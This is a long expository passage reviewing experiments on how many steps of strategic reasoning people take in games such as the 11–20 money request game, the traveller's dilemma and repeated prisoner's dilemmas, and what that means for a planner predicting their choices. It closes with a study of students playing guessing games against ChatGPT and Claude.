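Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* that people often change depth between almost identical games, where they have little reason to change their expectations. This suggests that changing beliefs are not the whole explanation. The working version of the paper describes an experiment in which 224 students at the University of Valencia played 20 games, grouped into five classes of four, without feedback. The games in each class differed only in two payoffs, one for each player, which were either 20 or 80.

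One class of games was the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount from 110 to 200, and both receive the lower of the two claims. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty. Each player has a payoff number that sets the size of their own bonus or penalty. A level-1 player expects a random claim, so only their own number matters to them. They should claim 160 or 170 when it is 20 and 110 when it is 80. A level-2 player expects a level-1 rival, whose claim depends only on the rival's number. They should claim 150 or 160 when that number is 20 and 110 when it is 80, whatever their own number is. A person with a fixed depth should therefore react to only one of the two numbers.

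Few students showed a consistent depth of reasoning. Cooper and colleagues counted a student as consistently level 1 in a class of games if their choice moved in the predicted direction both times their own number changed, and never made the move predicted for level 2 when the rival's number changed. On average, about 20% of students met this standard in each of the three classes designed for the test, and another 2% met the matching standard for level 2. Only one student in 224 was consistent across all three classes.

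A few careless choices could make a person with a fixed depth fail the test, so Cooper and colleagues also fitted statistical models that allow for mistakes. They estimated that 89% of students switched between levels. This included 46% who switched only from one class to another and 43% who switched within a class. The test also assumes level-k. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player expects some opponents to choose at random and may react to both numbers without changing depth. The estimated share of switchers was still about 92% in a model of that kind.

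Confusion does not seem to be the cause either. In the last two classes, when students were most likely to be tired, they rarely picked an option that was worse than another no matter what the rival did. Students who scored higher on an abstract reasoning test used higher levels but were about as likely to switch as the others. Cooper and colleagues propose that the switching is partly due to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of choices with unknown odds.

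### Using an old measurement in a new task

A planner can still predict how a group will behave when many of its members switch levels between games, as long as the mix of levels in the group stays similar. Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four classes of games and used it to predict the average choices in a fifth, where players compete on price. On a scale from 110 to 200, the predictions for the four games in that class were all within about four points of the actual averages. A model in which every student had a fixed depth did about as well.

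Using a person's level in one game to predict their level in another can be less accurate than assuming the same level for everyone. A planner that assumed level 1 for everyone would have been correct for half of Georganas and colleagues' students in the guessing games as a whole, while one that carried over each student's level from the undercutting games would have been correct for 27%. For Chen and colleagues' students playing against computers, assuming one step for everyone and carrying over each student's level from the ring games would both have been correct 38% of the time.

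The earlier measurement is more useful if the planner first learns how the two tasks are related. Among Chen and colleagues' students, the best simple rule is to predict four steps in the guessing games for anyone who took four in the ring games, and one step for everyone else. This is right for 53% of them, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the rule was derived from the same students. The planner would need data from people who had done both tasks, and the same rule could fail for another pair of tasks. A robot that has data only on how someone played a number game should start from how people in general behave at doorways, and revise that estimate as it watches the person approach.

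## Depth when the reward is larger: the 11–20 game

A person's depth can differ between games, and it may also change within one game when there is more to win. Most tests of this idea use a game that Arad and Rubinstein introduced in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012). Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

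A level-0 player ignores the other player and asks for 20, the largest amount they can be sure of getting. A level-1 player expects the other player to ask for 20, so they ask for 19 and hope to receive 39. A level-2 player asks for 18 and a level-3 player asks for 17.

Depth is easier to read here than in the guessing game, because the level-1 choice depends less on what level 0 is. If the other player chooses at random, each number from 11 to 19 has a 10% chance of winning the bonus, which is worth 2 shekels on average. Asking for 19 then brings in 21 shekels on average, compared with 20 for asking for 20, so 19 is still the best choice. Players also don't need to be certain about each other, since asking for 18 is best whenever the chance that the other player asks for 19 is above 52.5%, whatever else they might do. Undercutting costs the other player nothing, so kindness gives nobody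 a reason to avoid it.

Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Other students in the study played one of two variants:

| Request | Steps from 20 | Original rules (108 people) | 20 can also win the bonus (72) | Every step costs the same (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
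| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or more | 20% | 8% | 15% |

Under the original rules, 74% of students asked for 17, 18 or 19. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% were. When the students explained their choices afterwards, almost everyone who had asked for 18 or 19 described reasoning in steps, as did 77% of those who had asked for 17. A very low request is poor evidence of very deep reasoning, because students who asked for less than 17 often wrote that they had guessed, and only one described 16 as the result of four steps.

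Students might have stopped at 17 because each further step gives up another guaranteed shekel. The variant in the last column of the table tests this. There, 20 pays 20 shekels and every other number pays 17 plus any bonus, so a fourth step costs no more than the first. Few students took the fourth step, and the most common choice was 19.

In the other variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. The steps down from 20 are the same, but the most common request moved from 17 to 19. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the rule made 20 more prominent, so students expected more people to choose it. The bonus was the same size in both versions, so depth can change a good deal without a change in the reward.

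### When to give up a safe 20

Suppose a planner plays by the original rules and assumes that the person is at level 1. It expects the person to request 19, so it requests 18 and receives 38 if it is right. If the person requests 17 instead, the planner receives only 18, when it could have guaranteed itself 20 by requesting 20.

The planner gives up 2 shekels for a chance at 20, so asking for 18 beats asking for 20 whenever the chance of 19 is above 10%. More generally, with a bonus of *B*, giving up *m* shekels pays when the chance *p* of winning the bonus satisfies

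$$20 - m + Bp > 20, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{m}{B}$$

Among the Tel Aviv students, 12% asked for 19. Against a randomly chosen student, a request for 18 would therefore earn 20.4 on average, barely more than the guaranteed 20. The best request is 17, which would earn 23.0 because 30% of the students asked for 18. A planner that assumed level 1 would request 18 and miss most of the available gain.

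If the bonus rises to 80, the threshold for asking for 18 falls from 10% to 2.5%. The larger bonus can also change the best request even if nobody else changes theirs. Against the same students, asking for 17 would now earn 41.0 on average and asking for 16 would earn 41.6. Someone who expected this mix of requests should move from 17 to 16 when the bonus rises, without reasoning any more deeply. This makes it harder to interpret experiments in which a larger bonus leads to lower requests.

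### The cost of another step

In Alaoui and Penta's model, people act as if they keep reasoning until the next step would take more mental effort than it is worth. That effort depends on the person and on how hard the game is to understand, and the value of the step depends on the payoffs.

The person looks just one step ahead, because they can't know what they would learn from steps they haven't taken. So they may stop at a hard step even if the later ones would be easy. Someone who gets past that step may see the pattern and follow it to the end.

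For some of their calculations, Alaoui and Penta set the value of a step at the most the person could gain by changing their current choice. Someone about to ask for 20, for example, would regret it most if the opponent asked for 19, since a request for 18 would have earned 38. The first step is therefore worth 18. The table applies this rule to the version of the game in their experiment, with invented costs:

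| Step | Mental cost | Value with a bonus of 20 | Value with a bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 40 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 | 82 |

This person takes two steps for the small bonus and three for the large one. If the third step had cost 90, the larger bonus would have made no difference. The model predicts only that a larger reward will not make people think less, so an experiment that finds no change does not contradict it.

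A person's capacity is the number of reasoning steps they work through, but they may use fewer against an opponent they expect to be weaker. Someone who thinks the opponent is the better reasoner plays at full capacity, because they can't work out the steps beyond it. A larger bonus for both players can therefore lower requests by increasing a person's own capacity or by leading them to expect the opponent to reason further.

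### Bonuses of 20 and 80 tokens

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They changed one rule so that two players who ask for the same number each get 10 extra. Under the original rules, the best reply to 11 is 20, which starts the cycle again, so a request for 19 could come from level 1 or level 11. With the new rule, the best reply to 11 is 11, so the steps end there.

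The bonus was either 20 or 80 tokens, worth €1 or €4. Students faced a new opponent each time and did not learn the results until the end, which limited the effects of practice.

Alaoui and Penta divided the students into two groups to vary their beliefs about opponents. Half of the sessions separated mathematics and science students from humanities students, and the other half separated high scorers from low scorers on a test of logic and strategic puzzles. Students knew their own group and their opponent's. They played against their own group, against the other group, and against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing someone in that member's own group. The last condition tested whether students considered what their opponent believed about the opponent's own rival.

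The average requests were:

| Group | Opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science students and high scorers | Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| | Other group, playing each other | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Humanities students and low scorers | Own group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| | Other group, playing each other | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The average request fell by 0.5 to 1.4 tokens when the bonus rose, and all six falls were statistically significant. These averages can mislead, because people who choose at random from 11 to 20 average 15.5, about the same as the humanities students and low scorers with the large bonus. But random choice doesn't explain the whole shift, because in most of the comparisons the most common requests also moved down, from 19 and 18 to 18 and 17.

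Beliefs about opponents had less effect. With the small bonus, the science students and high scorers asked for more when they faced the other group than when they faced their own, as the model predicts for people who expect weaker opponents. This difference was only weakly significant (at the 10% level), but it was clearer when the opponents had been playing each other. The amounts that humanities students and low scorers asked for did not differ measurably between opponents.

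With the large bonus, neither group showed a clear pattern. The only significant difference was between the second and third conditions for the science students and high scorers, and it went against the prediction. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected the other group to reason almost as well as they did once there was enough money at stake. This explanation would fit the results, but Alaoui and Penta proposed it after seeing them.

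They also applied the model to earlier experiments by Goeree and Holt, including a traveller's dilemma with claims from 180 to 300. With a penalty of 5 for claiming more than the other player, about 80% of people claimed close to the maximum, and with a penalty of 180, about 80% claimed close to the minimum. More steps of reasoning could explain the difference, but so could a single step. A level-1 player who expects the other player to claim at random should claim 290 with the small penalty and 180 with the large one.

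Another of Goeree and Holt's comparisons adds 300 to every payoff. The model bases the value of thinking on differences between payoffs, so this should not change people's choices. Among players choosing a column of the payoff table, the share picking the most popular option fell only slightly, from 68% to 64%. Among those choosing a row, the share picking the more popular option rose from 68% to 84%, which fits the model less well.

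### Thinking harder, or expecting others to

The first experiment raised the bonus for both players at once, so it could not show whether players reasoned further themselves or expected their opponents to. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020) separated the two explanations. In the design described in an earlier version of the study, by Alaoui and Penta, a person with a bonus of 80 plays against a number that someone else chose in a game where both players had a bonus of 20. Because the opponent chose the number in that other game, the person's larger bonus gives them no reason to expect a different choice. Raising the opponents' bonus to 80 as well then shows the effect of expecting them to reason further.

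The clearest test had 60 new students and no group labels. Raising only a student's own bonus lowered requests, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). When the opponents' bonus was raised as well, requests fell by a further 0.55 on average (p = 0.023). Students therefore seem to have considered how the reward would affect other people.

The same 60 students took the tutorial described earlier, then played against choices made by people who had not taken it. Their requests did not change significantly, which suggests that their beliefs about opponents, rather than their capacity, had been limiting their depth.

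Under the model, raising a student's own bonus should have had no effect if capacity was not the limit. The near-significant fall may be chance, or it may reflect the trade-off in the previous calculation. A student who is unsure what the opponent will do has more reason to give up a few tokens when the bonus is 80, and fixing the opponent's choice does not remove this effect.

The tutorial made more difference to the students in the labelled groups, 80 of whom took it. When they played against their own group, it lowered requests by 0.71 among science students and high scorers and by 0.85 among humanities students and low scorers. When humanities students and low scorers faced the other group, requests fell by 1.92, so capacity had limited how far some of them reasoned. When science students and high scorers faced the other group, requests fell by only about 0.3, and the 2017 version is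 inconsistent about whether that fall was significant.

Forty of the labelled students also played the version with unequal bonuses. When playing against their own group, the science students and high scorers asked for 0.74 less when only their own bonus rose, and raising the opponents' bonus had no detectable further effect. When the opponents came from the other group, both changes lowered requests. None of the changes had a significant effect on the humanities students and low scorers. These results are weaker evidence than those from the 60 students without labels, because the sample was small and the instructions were complicated.

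### Raising every payoff in proportion

A cleaner test would make the game more valuable without changing how its options compare. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) did this in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* by having each point add one percentage point to the chance of receiving a larger prize instead of $2. Everyone saw the same payoff table, but the larger prize was $2.50 for some people and $22 for others, so a point was worth 40 times as much to the second group.

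They tested 834 people online in 2020 and another 880 for a 2026 revision of the paper. Each person made one paid choice among four options, in one of two games. Reaching the equilibrium takes two steps of reasoning in the simpler game and three in the harder one. As in the previous study, each opponent was playing against someone else, so the researchers could vary a person's prize and the opponent's prize separately.

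This is how people chose when their opponents had the small prize. An "always worse" option pays less than another option whatever the opponent does.

| Choice | Simpler game, $2.50 | Simpler game, $22 | Harder game, $2.50 | Harder game, $22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always worse | 28% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Level 1 | 40% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| Level 2 | 32% (equilibrium) | 50% (equilibrium) | 32% | 43% |
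| Level 3 | – | – | 14% (equilibrium) | 14% (equilibrium) |

The larger prize moved people away from bad options and towards level 2 in both games. It did not move them to level 3, but this doesn't show that they were unable to take a third step, because level 3 was less profitable than level 2. Against the actual choices of opponents with the small prize, level 2 earned about 48 points on average and level 3 earned about 34. Against opponents with the large prize, the averages were 46 and 44.

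Some of the shift came from fewer mistakes. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also asked people to estimate how likely the opponent was to make each choice. The share of people who chose the best option given their own estimates was 40 to 50% with the small prize and 60 to 70% with the large one. People offered the large prize also thought opponents were less likely to pick an option that was always worse and, in the simpler game, more likely to pick the equilibrium choice. So the reward seems to affect both how people think about the opponent and how reliably they act on their conclusions.

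The opponent's prize had little effect on choices. Raising it increased equilibrium choices by 5.8 percentage points in the simpler game, short of the usual threshold for significance, and had no clear effect in the harder game. People seem to have underestimated how much the prize mattered to others. In the simpler game, 32% of opponents with the small prize chose the equilibrium, compared with 57% with the large prize, but the probability people assigned to that choice rose by only about 2 points.

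This contrasts with the 60 Barcelona students, who did respond to their opponents' larger bonus. Differences between the games may partly explain this. In the 11–20 game, the best reply changes if the opponent's number changes by one. In the simpler of these two games, the equilibrium choice is the best reply to both level 1 and level 2, so many people had no reason to switch.

### Thinking time, time pressure and memory load

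People should take longer to decide if larger rewards make them reason further. With the $22 prize, they took 40 to 45% longer in both games. Those who took longer were more likely to choose level 2 and no more likely to choose level 3, though this is only a correlation.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, timed people in the guessing game and in several variants of the 11–20 game. Deeper choices took longer in both, which supports the idea that they require more steps. In the 11–20 games, higher rewards led to deeper choices, as in Alaoui and Penta's experiment, but people made those choices faster.

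Their explanation is that people compare two options more quickly when one is much better than the other. A larger reward can therefore lead people to take more steps but spend less time on each. For example, someone might take two ten-second steps when the reward is small and three six-second steps when it is large, reasoning one step further but finishing two seconds sooner.

But Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves reanalysed the published data and found that higher rewards increased thinking time on average. Times were longer in five of the eight versions of the game, shorter in two and unchanged in one. The overall direction differs between the two analyses, so a planner should be cautious about using a person's hesitation to judge whether a larger reward has made them think further.

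Limiting people's time has no consistent effect either. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier describe a 2013 study by Lindner and Sutter in which time pressure moved choices in the 11–20 game closer to equilibrium. Lindner and Sutter warn that this may partly reflect random choices. Random choices would have that effect because people rarely ask for 15 or 16, and the equilibrium includes many such requests. In a 2018 study of games with three options per player, Spiliopoulos and colleagues found no move towards equilibrium under time pressure. People used simpler rules, and more of them played at level 1.

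There is less evidence on memory load, which means giving people something to remember while they play. Allred and colleagues found in 2016 that the effect of having fewer mental resources differed between classes of games, so a planner can't assume that a busy person always reasons one step less.

### What a larger bonus means for the planner

Suppose a planner has correctly learned that a person asks for 19 when the bonus is 20, and the bonus then rises to 80 for both players. The larger bonus gives the planner more reason to gamble, but it may also change the person's request.

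If the person might now ask for either 19 or 18, the planner chooses between 18 and 17. Asking for 17 guarantees one shekel less than asking for 18, so it is better only if the person is more likely to ask for 18 than for 19 by over 1.25 percentage points. With the old bonus, the difference had to exceed 5 points. The planner's best request is therefore more sensitive to the person's depth, while its old estimate of that depth has become less reliable.

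A wrong guess also costs more when the bonus is larger. If the person has moved to 17, a planner that still requests 18 receives 18 shekels, while requesting 16 would have earned 96, so the mistake costs 78 shekels. With a bonus of 20, requesting 16 would have earned 36, and the same mistake would have cost 18.

The planner should also consider whose bonus has changed and whether the person knows. If only the planner's bonus rises, a person who doesn't know has no new reason to choose differently, but one who does may lower their own request because they expect the planner to reason further. The 60 Barcelona students responded to their opponents' rewards in this way, but most people in the online experiment did not, so the planner should give some weight to both possibilities.

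## Depth after experience: 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas

A planner will often deal with people who have faced the same situation many times, and practice may have changed how deeply they reason. Gill and Rosokha studied this with 394 Purdue University students who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against randomly chosen opponents.

In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players decide whether to cooperate or defect. Here, each player got 25 points if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the student's version of the game. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same opponent, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

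Defecting always earns more in a single round, so everyone at level 1 or above should defect, and choices in individual rounds don't show how deeply a player reasons. Over a whole game, cooperating can earn more because many opponents return it. The students therefore chose one of ten strategies at the start of each game, and the computer played it for them. The strategies included always defecting, always cooperating, tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) and grim (cooperate until the opponent defects, then defect for the rest of the game).

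The best strategy depends on what the opponent is likely to choose. Suppose the opponent either always defects or plays grim. Against someone who always defects, always defecting earns 100 points on average and grim earns 87. Against a grim opponent, the averages depend on the reward for cooperating:

| Reward for joint cooperation | Always defect earns | Grim earns | Grim is better if the chance of a grim opponent is above |
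|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 125 | 128 | 81% |
| 40 | 125 | 160 | 27% |
| 48 | 125 | 192 | 16% |

### Why the choice of strategy is not enough

In Gill and Rosokha's model, a level-0 player chooses randomly among the ten strategies, so a level-1 player thinks an opponent is equally likely to choose any of them. A level-2 player expects opponents to choose only strategies that do well against a random choice. Gill and Rosokha left out higher levels because working them out with ten strategies seemed too demanding to be plausible.

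With the lowest reward, always defecting fits both levels, so the researchers also asked students in the first and last games to estimate how many people would choose each strategy. Students earned more for accurate estimates. In the first game, they didn't know about this question until after they had chosen, so it could not affect their choice.

One student who always defected was certain that others would do the same, and the researchers put this student at level 2. Another student also always defected, but expected half of the others to always defect and half to punish each defection twice. Those beliefs match neither level, so the researchers didn't assign this student to either.

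Few students fit a level exactly, so the researchers had to decide how much error to allow. Hardly anyone fit a level when they allowed very little, and most students fit both levels when they allowed a lot. They chose the margin that put the most students at exactly one level, which accepted strategies and beliefs that earned up to 11 or 12% less than the ideal.

### More level 2, less level 1

| Students whose choice and beliefs fitted | First game | 25th game |
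|---|---|---|
| Only level 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Only level 2 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students who fitted exactly one level, the share at level 2 rose from 58% to 81%. When the researchers assigned students who fitted both levels to the closer one, level 1 still fell from 41.6% to 28.9% of all students, and level 2 rose from 27.7% to 37.1%. These group shares do not show how many individuals moved from level 1 to level 2. About a third of the students fitted neither level even after 24 games.

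Students also took a short test in which they completed visual patterns. Among those who fitted only one level, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had about the same effect on high and low scorers.

Level-2 players were more hostile in some games but not in others. In the first game, with the lowest reward, 84% of the students closest to level 2 always defected, compared with 27% of those closest to level 1. With the highest reward, none of the level-2 students chose a strategy that began with defection. A planner therefore has to account for the payoffs to predict whether someone who has moved up a level will cooperate.

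Gill and Rosokha interpret the change as a shift towards deeper reasoning. But by the last game the students had also seen how 24 opponents played. With the lowest reward, about three-quarters of the level-1 students started out with a strategy that defects in the first round. A student who met many such opponents could come to expect defection just from remembering past games, and would then look like a level-2 player. The number of students in groups with roughly even beliefs fell from 187 to 113, which could be either because they reasoned further or because they had learned what people usually do.

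### How fast guesses fall

Repeated guessing games raise the same problem, but the effect of new information is easier to calculate in them. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) had 780 students at the University of Arizona play ten rounds in fixed groups of three. The guess closest to 70% of the group's average won $6, and everyone saw all three guesses after each round. The students had first taken a reasoning test, and knew whether each member of their group had scored in the top or bottom half.

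High and low scorers began with almost the same average guess, about 43. By the tenth round, the average had fallen to 4.3 in groups of only high scorers (roughly 23% a round) and 8.2 in groups of only low scorers (roughly 17% a round). In the last two rounds, all three players chose the equilibrium of 0 in 29% of cases in the high-scorer groups and 13% in the low-scorer groups.

If everyone took one step from the previous average without making mistakes, guesses would fall even faster, by 30% a round, and end below 2. Mistakes slow the fall because, once guesses are close to 0, most mistaken guesses are too high. A few players also chose 100, accounting for 106 of 7,800 guesses. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"*, suggest that such players are frustrated or mistakenly hope to win by pulling up the average.

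If two players choose 4 and the third chooses 100, the average is 36. A player who always takes two steps from the last average will then guess about 18, far higher than before, despite reasoning just as deeply. So how fast a group's guesses fall is a poor measure of how deeply its members reason.

### The same steps from a lower start

Guesses can fall between rounds because people take more steps, or because they take the same number of steps from a lower starting point. In the first round of Nagel's two-thirds game, the average guess was 36.7. If players use that average as their new level 0, one step gives 24.5 and two steps give 16.3.

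The table continues this calculation, assuming that everyone takes the same number of steps in every round after the first. It also shows the depth an observer would infer by counting steps from 50 in every round.

| Round | Everyone takes one step | Apparent depth from 50 | Everyone takes two steps | Apparent depth from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 (actual average) | 0.8 | 36.7 (actual average) | 0.8 |
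| 2 | 24.5 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Depth stays constant after the first round in both cases, but the observer would think it was rising by one or two steps a round. A planner that assumed level 2 and always counted from 50 would predict a guess of 22.2 in every round. That would be close in the second round of the one-step case but twice the actual guess by the fourth. A planner that assumed one step and updated the starting point would be right in every round. So a fixed-depth assumption can stay accurate even when people learn a great deal, if the planner updates the starting point.

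### Separating depth from the starting point

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to compare each guess with the previous average. If the target is a fraction *p* of the average, the number of steps from that average is

$$k = \frac{\ln(\text{guess} / \text{previous average})}{\ln p}$$

In Nagel's game, a player who guesses 24.5 after an average of 36.7 has taken one step. If everyone does this, the next average is 24.5. A player who then guesses 16.3 is still taking one step, while one who guesses 10.9 is taking two. Counting steps from the previous average in this way, Nagel found no clear increase in depth over her four rounds.

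This calculation assumes that people start from the previous average, but they may not. If that average was 36.7, a player who guesses 16.3 could have taken two steps from it or one step from the previous winning number, 24.5. The player expects an average of 24.5 in both cases, so to tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask how the player arrived at that expectation.

Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, instead tested which model of learning best fitted all the players' choices in Nagel's data. In his model, players begin with a tendency to take a certain number of steps, see how well different numbers of steps would have done, and move towards those that would have done better. This model fitted the data much better than the other learning models he tried. Nagel's count and Stahl's model do not necessarily conflict, since individual players can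 change how many steps they take without any clear rise in the group's typical depth.

*Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games* tested an improved version of Stahl's model in two runs of 15 rounds, using games with five options per player. The results supported the improved version over a model in which everyone makes the best response to what the others did in the previous round. In the guessing game, players following that second model would always take one step from the previous average. The experiment is therefore evidence that a moving starting point and a constant single step don't explain all learning.

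### How much of the fall comes from deeper reasoning

Gill and Prowse's model includes both explanations. Level-0 players copy the group's previous average, so the starting point changes every round. Some players stay at one level throughout, while others gradually move up by one level between the second round and the tenth.

The table shows the estimated share who moved up. The average depths follow from the model's estimates of how many people were of each type.

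| Students | Moved up a level | Average depth in round 2 | Average depth in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, grouped together | 63% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Low scorers, grouped together | 66% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| High scorers in mixed groups | 60% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Low scorers in mixed groups | 28% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

These increases are small compared with the fall in guesses. If high scorers who played together had made no mistakes, they would have taken an average of about 18 steps each over the nine rounds after the first. If nobody had moved up a level, they would still have taken about 15. By this calculation, most of the fall comes from repeating the same steps from a lower starting point each round.

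The model allows people to move up levels over time but not down, so it could not have shown depth decreasing. Still, it fits the guesses significantly better than a version in which nobody changes level. In mixed groups, high scorers earned $0.27 more per round than low scorers in the first half of the experiment and $0.44 more in the second. The model helps to explain this growing gap, which the version without level changes did not reproduce.

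Gill and Prowse conjecture that low scorers in mixed groups learned less because losing discouraged them. High scorers also responded to their opponents' ability. Their average depth over the whole game was 1.97 when they played only other high scorers and 1.76 in mixed groups. Low scorers showed no such response. The people a planner models may therefore change by different amounts after the same amount of experience, depending on their ability and on whom they played.

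### Learning how deeply others reason

People may also change levels because they have learned something about their opponents. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013) assumes that players use past choices to estimate how deeply others reason and adjust their own level to match.

In the guessing game, for example, suppose a player sees the average fall from 36.7 to 16.3 and concludes that the others took two steps. If the player expects them to take two more, and so expects an average of about 7.2, the player should take three steps and guess 4.8. If the player expects them to take only one more, the player should take two steps and guess 7.2. The player's capacity may be the same in both cases, since only their belief about the others differs.

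Ho, Park and Su (2021) added learning by level-0 players in *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*. These players respond to what happened earlier, while higher-level players revise their beliefs about how deeply others reason. Both kinds of learning helped explain choices in the guessing game. Only level-0 learning mattered in a game where firms choose how much to produce, and only the revised beliefs mattered in an auction. A planner that has learned how people adapt in one setting may therefore need a different account of learning in another.

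### New opponents

Some of what people learn from one opponent may still apply to the next. The students in Gill and Rosokha's experiment changed opponents between games, so getting to know one person cannot fully explain the shift the researchers found. In Gill and Prowse's experiment the groups never changed, so we can't tell from the results whether players would have kept reasoning more deeply with new opponents.

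*Essays on Strategic Sophistication* (Zhao, 2021) tests what people learn from a new opponent's past choices. In an online experiment, 156 students first played five rounds of the 11–20 game without seeing any results. Practice alone did not make them reason more deeply. Their requests rose by about 0.11 per round, which means slightly fewer steps of reasoning.

Seventy-two of the students then played the same game for ten more rounds. They faced a different opponent every two rounds, and in every second round they saw the five requests the opponent had made in the first part. With this information, the share of requests at level 3 rose from 14% to 26%, and the share at level 0 fell from 20% to 12%. In 41% of cases, students chose exactly one level above the opponent's most recent request, and in 14% they copied it.

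The other 84 students moved to a game with numbers from 6 to 15, where they could no longer use the old requests directly. Seeing an opponent's history did not significantly change the overall mix of levels. But students who saw that their opponent had started at a higher level in the old game tended to choose a higher level themselves, by about an eighth of a level for each extra level in the opponent's first request.

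Zhao concludes that people can learn about an opponent's depth in one game and use that knowledge in another. However, the new game was the old one with every number reduced by five, so this is weak evidence that the same holds for games that differ more. The students may also have learned about the opponent without becoming better at reasoning.

### New games

Improvements in people's reasoning are easier to see when a game has a winning method to discover. In the game of 21, two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 18 is sure to win, because the opponent can only make it 19 or 20. The same is true of 15, 12 and every lower multiple of three. Dufwenberg and colleagues (2010) found that people who had played a shorter version, ending at 6, applied what they learned to the longer one.

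Zhao also describes a 2010 study by Rick and Weber, who gave players time to reflect after each game but no feedback. Players still applied what they had learned in earlier games to later ones. Since they had seen no results, they could not have copied a new starting point. Players could solve every game by repeatedly ruling out bad choices, so the same method worked each time.

Skills from a more distant activity may not carry over as reliably. Gill and Prowse compare two studies of chess players in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. A player who reasons back from the last turn should stop immediately. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found in 2009 that 69% of tournament chess players did so when they moved first, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff in 2011, only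 4% stopped immediately, and none of the grandmasters did.

Expertise in one game is therefore an unreliable sign of deep reasoning in another. Within a familiar game, a planner may learn more by considering which of its own past choices the person has seen. In the 11–20 game, half of Zhao's students who saw that another student's latest request was 18 asked for 17. If people responded the same way to a planner that had just requested 18, the planner should next ask for 16, which would earn 26 tokens on average, whereas repeating 18 would earn about 20.

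## People and language models guessing about each other

How many steps ahead a person thinks depends partly on who they think their opponent is. That opponent may now be a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that produces text. The person has to guess what the model will choose, a planner built on a language model has to predict what the person will choose, and either can be wrong.

### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

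*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) compares how the same people play the guessing game against humans and against language models. In April 2024, 72 students played the two-thirds version in groups of three for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

The students guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while more than a third guessed higher, by 7 points. Much of the shift came from students who moved to 0, the equilibrium. Three students chose 0 against other students, and eleven chose it against the models. Without the guesses of 0, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2.

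Because the games against people always came first, practice may explain part of the change. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 experiment by Weber in which guesses fell from round to round even when players got no feedback. In one of Barak and Costa-Gomes's four sessions, the two-thirds game against people was the first game the students played. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Among the remaining 54 students, the number who guessed zero still rises from three to nine, but that increase is also not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066).

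Barak and Costa-Gomes also looked at whether stronger reasoners were more likely to move to 0. They identified these students partly through two-player games, in which 0 can never lose because the lower of two guesses is always closer to two-thirds of their average. To qualify, a student had to choose 0 in at least one of these games, find the winning guess when the others' numbers were known, and choose consistently with their own predictions about other students. About 36% of this group chose 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the rest, but the difference was again not quite significant. The paper also gives the group's size as 12 in one place and 17 in another. Such a difference would fit a 2016 study by Fehr and Huck, in which people below a certain level of cognitive ability did not adjust to their opponents at all.

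Of the eleven students who chose 0 against the models, six wrote afterwards that the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. The three players would split the prize equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was, so expecting cooperation does not by itself explain why these four picked 0. They had probably also noticed that 0 is the equilibrium.

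The instructions may have encouraged these beliefs. They called the opponents "advanced language models" and then "advanced" chatbots, so some students may have been responding to the description rather than to what they already thought of ChatGPT and Claude.

### Two guesses of 50

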